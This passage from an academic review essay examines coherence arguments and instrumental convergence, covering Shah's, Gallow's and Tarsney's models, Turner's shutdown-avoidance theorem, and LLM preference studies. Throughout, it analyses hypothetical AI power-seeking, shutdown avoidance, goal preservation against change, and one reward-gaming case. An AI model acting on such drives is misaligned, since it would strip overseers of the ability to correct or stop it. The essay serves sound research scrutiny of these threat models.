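Bales argues that even if AGI did act as if it maximized expected utility, we could infer nothing about its behaviour from this alone. He gives the example of an agent that starts with an apple, then pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent seems to have circular preferences and to have wasted three pennies.

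But perhaps its tastes depend on the time. Suppose it gets a utility of 1 each from having a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3. Any other fruit at those times gives it 0, and each penny it spends lowers its utility by 0.01. Making all three trades yields 2.97, while keeping the apple throughout yields 1. On this description, the agent has transitive preferences and is maximizing its utility.

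Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, had already given a general recipe. Take any policy, meaning a rule for what the agent does after each possible history of the world, and define the utility of taking action a after history h as follows:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Following the policy gives a utility of 1 at every step, and any other policy gives less. Shah noted that others had used the construction before him, and a co-author of an earlier paper that used it added a correction in the comments. If the agent can be shut down, deviating once might keep it running longer and increase its total utility, so the utility has to stay at 0 forever after the first deviation. Shah had assumed an agent that never stops, for which either version works.

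By this standard, an agent that always picks the option labeled "A" is a maximizer, just like the twitching creature. Shah also imagined a world without uncertainty, in which an AI could predict everything. The AI would be no less dangerous there, but the axioms would require little more of it than transitive preferences. He found it absurd to conclude from transitivity alone that AI is a threat.

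The recipe works because it lets utility depend on whole histories, including the agent's own actions. If utility depended only on the state of the world at a given time, the theorem would imply more about behaviour, but Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI's utility would be so limited. Designers could also use this freedom. One LessWrong writer described a trading agent that copies a profit-maximizer's choice when that choice is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. That agent also maximizes a utility function, and it never breaks the law for profit.

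A reply on LessWrong, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. A later commenter on Shah's post looked for that connection in training, arguing that reinforcement learning that grades results will penalize a system for going round in circles, so it should also eliminate any preference for histories full of circular trades. Another commenter answered that this was a good argument, but that it added the premise Shah had said was missing, that the agent cares about outcomes. That seems right. Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI, and denies only that the axioms prove it.

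To make the model informative, Bales proposes restricting which utility functions can be attributed to AGI. The model must also limit the probabilities, since an observer could otherwise adjust those to fit any behaviour. The restrictions could come from studying current AI, if AGI descends from it, or from an argument that AGI will have simple utility functions because these take less computation. Either way, applying the model requires substantive knowledge of AGI from the start. The coherence argument had seemed attractive partly because it appeared to yield predictions without such knowledge.

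Grace's answer to the triviality objection requires preferences that exist apart from behaviour. She illustrated this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their disagreement. Bales instead defines preferences by behaviour and takes no position on what happens inside the system, so he needs another way to make the model informative.

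### What Bales keeps

Bales suggests replacing Avoidance with the claim that development will push AGI toward approximating an agent that nobody can exploit. The push should be strongest in situations that the system is likely to meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This is close to Grace's "force", which also makes coherence more likely without guaranteeing it, but Bales adds an account of where the force should be strongest.

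Since AGI will operate among humans, it might act like a maximizer in most of its dealings with them and less so elsewhere. Bales cites Yudkowsky's qualified version of the argument here, though their reasons differ. Yudkowsky focuses on whether a human could foresee an inconsistency, while Bales asks whether removing it is worthwhile. On Bales's account, an inconsistency that does the agent little harm may survive even if everyone can see it, and Yudkowsky had allowed for something similar.

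Bales also doubts that one model will be enough. If we know enough about an AI's goals to restrict its utility function, we may learn more from that knowledge than from the mathematics. He would keep expected utility theory but use it alongside informal ideas about goals, predictive processing (a model of the mind from cognitive science), and game theory for dealings between AI systems, people and institutions. He describes such models as "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty".

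### Measuring coherence in language models

Neither Grace nor Bales could say how strong the push toward coherence is. Researchers have since measured whether more capable language models have more coherent preferences. This work bears mainly on Avoidance.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which outcome they preferred in pairs drawn from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. A model answering at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

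Mazeika and colleagues also tested the expected-utility formula. They used the models' choices to estimate utilities for outcomes and for lotteries over those outcomes, then compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The difference shrank as models became more capable. When they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. The triviality objection doesn't apply to these results because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance, so a utility function could have failed to fit the choices.

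Models can state preferences without having to act on them, however. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model had to choose and answer one question from each of 900 pairs, mostly taken from Quora. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position, which makes cycles more likely. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 across the remaining 14. In another experiment, which used professional tasks, excluding models on the same basis left 13, and the correlation was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

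Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model because they consider circular choices incoherent whatever the cause. Someone might disagree because, in the fruit trades, a model that always picks the first option has consistent preferences if an option's position counts as part of the outcome. But a trader who controlled the order of the options could still get that model to trade in circles, so the figures for all models are the better guide to exploitation.

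The trend supports the weaker claim that Bales and Grace share, but the studies don't show what causes the trend. More capable models may simply give fewer careless answers, without any pressure to avoid losses. Both studies also count cycles, and a cycle costs a model money only if someone finds it and trades on it. The studies provide less evidence about Completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign of Completeness, but the test for a preferential gap is to improve one option slightly and see whether that settles the choice.

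*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the method of Mazeika and colleagues, who assume that a model has one underlying score for each outcome, with random noise added, so that any cycle comes from the noise. If that were true and the noise were independent from choice to choice, a model that picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time would have to pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. Every model tested violated this condition significantly on every dataset, and no single ranking with independent noise could explain the violations. Several rankings together predicted the choices better. A model with several rankings resembles the company board more than a single maximizer, and a low rate of cycles doesn't rule out that a model has several.

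## Gallow on what an expected-utility maximizer would do, and the replies, 2024 to 2026

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) assumes a superintelligent agent that maximizes expected utility, and asks what anyone could predict about it without knowing what it wants. He doesn't ask whether AI will maximize expected utility.

Omohundro had predicted that such an agent would have his four drives, almost whatever its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this prediction its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, such as making paperclips or calculating digits of π. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that agents with very different final goals would still pursue many of the same means. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's goals, improving one's thinking, developing better technology and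 acquiring more resources. He saw this as a reason to fear that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe. On the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, the page *Instrumental Convergence* compares these means to fuel, since almost all drivers must stop to refuel, whatever their destinations.

Gallow finds two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that resources, technology and so on would help most agents reach their goals. The second is that most agents would pursue them, and only this claim predicts behaviour. Bostrom infers the second claim from the first, but Gallow thinks the inference fails. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his projects, yet he doesn't try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. Similarly, if an AI wants only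 to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop better technology would delay the milk.

Some people reply that a superintelligence could get these things with only small downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small already assumes something about its desires. This addresses only part of the reply, because greater intelligence should also raise the chance of success, whatever the agent wants. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions the first claim as well. He argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the main accounts, one of which is based on probability, supports the alarming conclusion.

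### Desires drawn at random

Gallow represents the agent's desires by a function D, which gives each possible world a number. A world is a complete way things could turn out, and a higher number means that it satisfies the agent's desires better. The agent uses these numbers as its utilities and maximizes expected utility. Because an observer doesn't know D, Gallow treats its values as random, under three conditions:

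- The observer expects every world to satisfy the agent equally well, to a degree μ.
- For each world, D is as likely to be above μ by a given amount as below it by that amount.
- The values of different worlds are independent, so learning how much the agent likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes another.

Gallow also assumes that a world includes the agent's own choices, so two different acts never lead to the same world. He doesn't want to rule out in advance that an agent that loves calculating π might dislike any history in which it stops to collect resources. So for any act, some desires make it the best one, much as Shah's recipe makes any behaviour maximize some utility function. Gallow then asks how probable such desires are.

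His first probabilistic result is that, for any two acts A and B, the agent is equally likely to prefer A to B or B to A. This is because each possible set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which every world that was above μ is below it by the same amount, and vice versa. The mirror image reverses the agent's ranking of A and B.

With three or more acts, some can be likelier than others to come out best. Suppose the value of every world comes from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Write P_A(W) for the probability of world W if the agent does A. The observer's uncertainty about the expected utility of A then has this standard deviation:

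σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is σ if the act is certain to lead to one world, and σ × √(4 × 1/16) = σ/2 if it spreads its probability evenly over four, because good and bad worlds partly cancel out. The certain act's expected utility therefore varies twice as much, which makes the act likelier to be the best option and likelier to be the worst. In a choice between one certain act and two acts that each spread over four worlds, the certain act is best about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have 38%, 33% and 29% chances of being best.

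Gallow also proves that each of n acts has at least a 1/2^(n − 1) chance of being the agent's choice. This is because an act has an even chance of beating each of its n − 1 rivals, and beating one makes it more likely to beat the next. The minimum is 25% for three acts, 12.5% for four, and about two in a million for twenty. No act in a one-off choice can have more than a 50% chance of being best, since it would have to beat every rival and has only an even chance against any one of them.

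### Three biases

Gallow finds that random desires still favour some kinds of choice. The first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance, as in the example above. He doubts that this supports Bostrom's list, because an agent can't easily foresee what it will do after improving its mind or what a new technology will lead to. When he posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), on LessWrong, a commenter asked whether the agent would want to eliminate other agents to make the world more predictable. Gallow replied that even if the world were more predictable afterwards, a plan to eliminate humans might be a gamble, since its result would depend on how they responded.

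The second bias is towards keeping one's desires, which is on Bostrom's list. Suppose the agent will later choose between a and b, and can first adopt new desires that would make it choose a. If it changes its desires, it gets a world with its new desires and a. If it keeps them, it gets whichever it prefers of two worlds with its old desires, one with a and one with b. When the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, there is a two in three chance that the agent's favourite is one of the worlds with its old desires, in which case it keeps them. Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions, but not all.

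The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. For example, a game might offer ten different prizes, one each day, and end when the agent takes one. The first prize has only a 10% chance of being the agent's favourite, so there is a 90% chance that the agent waits on the first day. Gallow finds this bias in agents that use resolute choice and in agents that use backward induction, although its size may differ between them.

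Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that this third bias differs from self-preservation and can favour risking death. The agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round that has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. All the later choices come after playing, so an agent with random desires will probably play. The example works because the safe option ends the game, and because the agent doesn't on average prefer worlds in which it lives. Outside such games, an agent usually keeps its options open by staying alive, so the case doesn't show that the bias will often favour risking death.

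Gallow also warns that an outcome can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. He concludes that the three biases give at most weak support to the prediction of catastrophe, and that learning more will require empirical work on what future AI systems want.

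### What the forum commenters found

The most persistent critic of Gallow's draft argued that its result about pairs of acts is not the relevant one, because when applied to long sequences of choices, it compares one complete plan with another. A first step can be very likely even if no single plan is, because many plans may begin with it. The critic imagined an agent that makes a million small changes to the world and can use its first turn to improve its technology so that every later change is ten times as large. Any one plan that starts with the improvement is as likely to beat a given alternative plan as to lose to it, but nearly all agents might still choose to improve their technology first.

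Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes conflict in such cases. If an early step opens up more choices, more plans include it, but those plans may also leave more to chance. The critic then removed both effects by assuming a fully predictable world in which the improvement doesn't change the number of available actions.

The critic is right that even odds between plans don't imply even odds between first steps, as Gallow's own waiting game illustrates. But under Gallow's conditions, the agent in the revised example is no more likely to start by improving its technology than to take any other first step. Each first step leads to the same number of complete histories, and if the values of those histories are independent and come from the same distribution, the agent's favourite is equally likely to follow any first step. Better technology becomes valuable only if the agent cares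 about the state of the world and gives similar states similar values. Then making changes ten times larger lets it reach states that differ much more from one another, and the best of these will probably be better than the best it could reach otherwise.

The third condition, independence, matters most, and other commenters objected to it because they expected an agent to value similar worlds similarly. Without independence, Gallow's even odds between two acts still hold as long as mirror-image desires are equally likely, but the guaranteed minimum probability for each act does not. For example, an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips, and always wants either more or fewer, will never choose the middle of three amounts, although Gallow's theorem would give that option at least a 25% chance.

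Another commenter objected to the idea of a "randomly selected goal". The commenter argued that the only distribution over goals that isn't arbitrary is the one that actual training methods produce, and that nobody has shown this distribution to be dangerous in the way Bostrom's argument requires. Gallow had set this issue aside. He granted that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task, and said he had chosen the most natural distribution he could find to be charitable to the thesis. He asked his critics for a better one.

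### Tarsney on power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a different model, which doesn't assume independence. Like Gallow, he assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. He says he is sceptical of the coherence argument, and adopts maximization because it is the standard account of choosing good means to one's ends. His conditions on random utilities are that swapping the values of any outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, that no range of utility functions is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

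Tarsney measures an agent's power by the lotteries it can bring about. He proves that if one situation offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random maximizer is more likely than not to choose the situation with the larger set. It can never do worse there, and for some utility functions the extra lotteries include something better. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the larger set with probability 1, because it can always improve on the smaller set's best lottery by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set.

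This reinstates several of the means on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent gets only the lottery that results from doing nothing, which a surviving agent could also choose. Free information can't shrink an agent's set of lotteries, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Money and computing power may enlarge the set in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this idealizes a good deal.

Gallow and Tarsney differ mainly on whether an outcome includes the way the agent reached it. If "a million paperclips after an upgrade" and "a million paperclips without one" are different outcomes, the upgraded agent can't bring about the second, and neither the lotteries available with the upgrade nor those available without it include all of the others. Gallow also treats the values of the two outcomes as unrelated, which seems too strong, because an agent that likes the first will probably like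 the second. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it equally likely to like or dislike seeking power for its own sake. Such attitudes would remove the certainty from his strongest result but should leave a tendency towards power. He doesn't work this out in detail.

In real choices, one option rarely offers everything the other does, so Tarsney looks for a way to compare sets of lotteries when neither contains the other. He proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will do under his conditions. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the others will prefer the first option, because its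 expected utility is 1 rather than about 0.92. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others will prefer the second, which gives it 0.25 rather than about 0.11. To rank the two options by power in a way that predicts behaviour, we would need to know which type of agent is more common.

Tarsney thinks the prediction is more useful for an AI that could get almost absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most maximizers would find such power tempting unless they already expected a very good result or getting it had very serious drawbacks. When many powerful agents keep one another in check, seeking power is risky and the theorems predict much less. One agent can also gain power without reducing anyone else's. For example, if everyone in a group would accept any member's choice of pizza toppings, each member has absolute power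 over the toppings.

### Must a maximizer keep its goals?

Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that it is required by instrumental rationality, which they define as taking suitable means to one's goals, whether or not those goals are worth having. They argue that abandoning a goal isn't irrational, because the agent hasn't yet failed to achieve the goal while it has it, and by the time it fails, the goal is no longer its own. In a discussion on LessWrong, Rhys Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely and is usually rational.

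A critic in the discussion adapted one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. The critic argued that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is refusing a necessary means to it. The paper already answers this objection by saying that ensuring one's own failure is normally irrational, but not when the missing means is having the goal. The critic replied that this kind of irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent still has the goal when the failure happens.

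The critic is right about an expected-utility maximizer of the kind Gallow describes. It uses its present desires to rank complete worlds, including those in which the wall stays half-painted, so it has a reason to press the button. Other commenters contrasted this agent with one that judges each future moment by whatever goal it will have then. The second agent has no such reason to protect its present goal, but it would want to rewrite itself, if it could, to have goals that are very easy to satisfy.

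The paper's argument is stronger against Bostrom's more general claim, which is meant to cover any rational agent. That claim needs the extra assumption that an agent judges the whole future by its present goals, and having a goal may not imply this. Southan found it plausible that people will build AI that protects its goals. That prediction would depend on how people design AI, not on instrumental rationality alone.

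### Thorstad on catastrophic power-seeking

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides Bostrom's thesis as Gallow does and adds a third, stronger claim, that many kinds of agent would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He argues that predicting catastrophe requires showing this third claim. As an illustration, he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because although the money would be useful, he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI might find power useful and still not want it at humanity's expense.

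His main target is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. It can enter a room that contains several further states, or a shutdown state, which it can never leave. They proved that, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many of the ways of rearranging those rewards favour entering the room as favour shutdown. They inferred that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, and conjectured that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

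Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem favours going there. One could accept this result, but then developers could remove the danger by telling their AI about Dreamland. Or one could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathizes with the second response, but it implies that we can't tell what an agent will do by counting states. His point resembles the forum commenters' objection to independence, though here it weakens an argument for power-seeking instead of one against it. Tarsney's first theorem is less vulnerable to this objection, because its proof relies on one set of lotteries containing another, not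 on swapping values.

Thorstad also doubts that swapping an agent's values shows much about how agents turn out. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped is possible, but Thorstad could not easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways to swap the values, most of which favour a crime, but it doesn't make him much more likely to commit one. An AI's values likewise depend on how it learns and what its developers train it on, and Turner and colleagues' model includes neither.

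Other arguments for power-seeking start from training. Developers may reward the wrong thing. For example, an agent rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen but doubts that they will make AI systems willing to disempower humanity, partly because language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering. This is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently when carrying out a task.

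Thorstad's objections leave the catastrophic claim unproved, and he claims no more than that. How reassuring this is depends on how likely power-seeking has to be before it is a serious concern. Tarsney thinks a 50% chance of it in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough.
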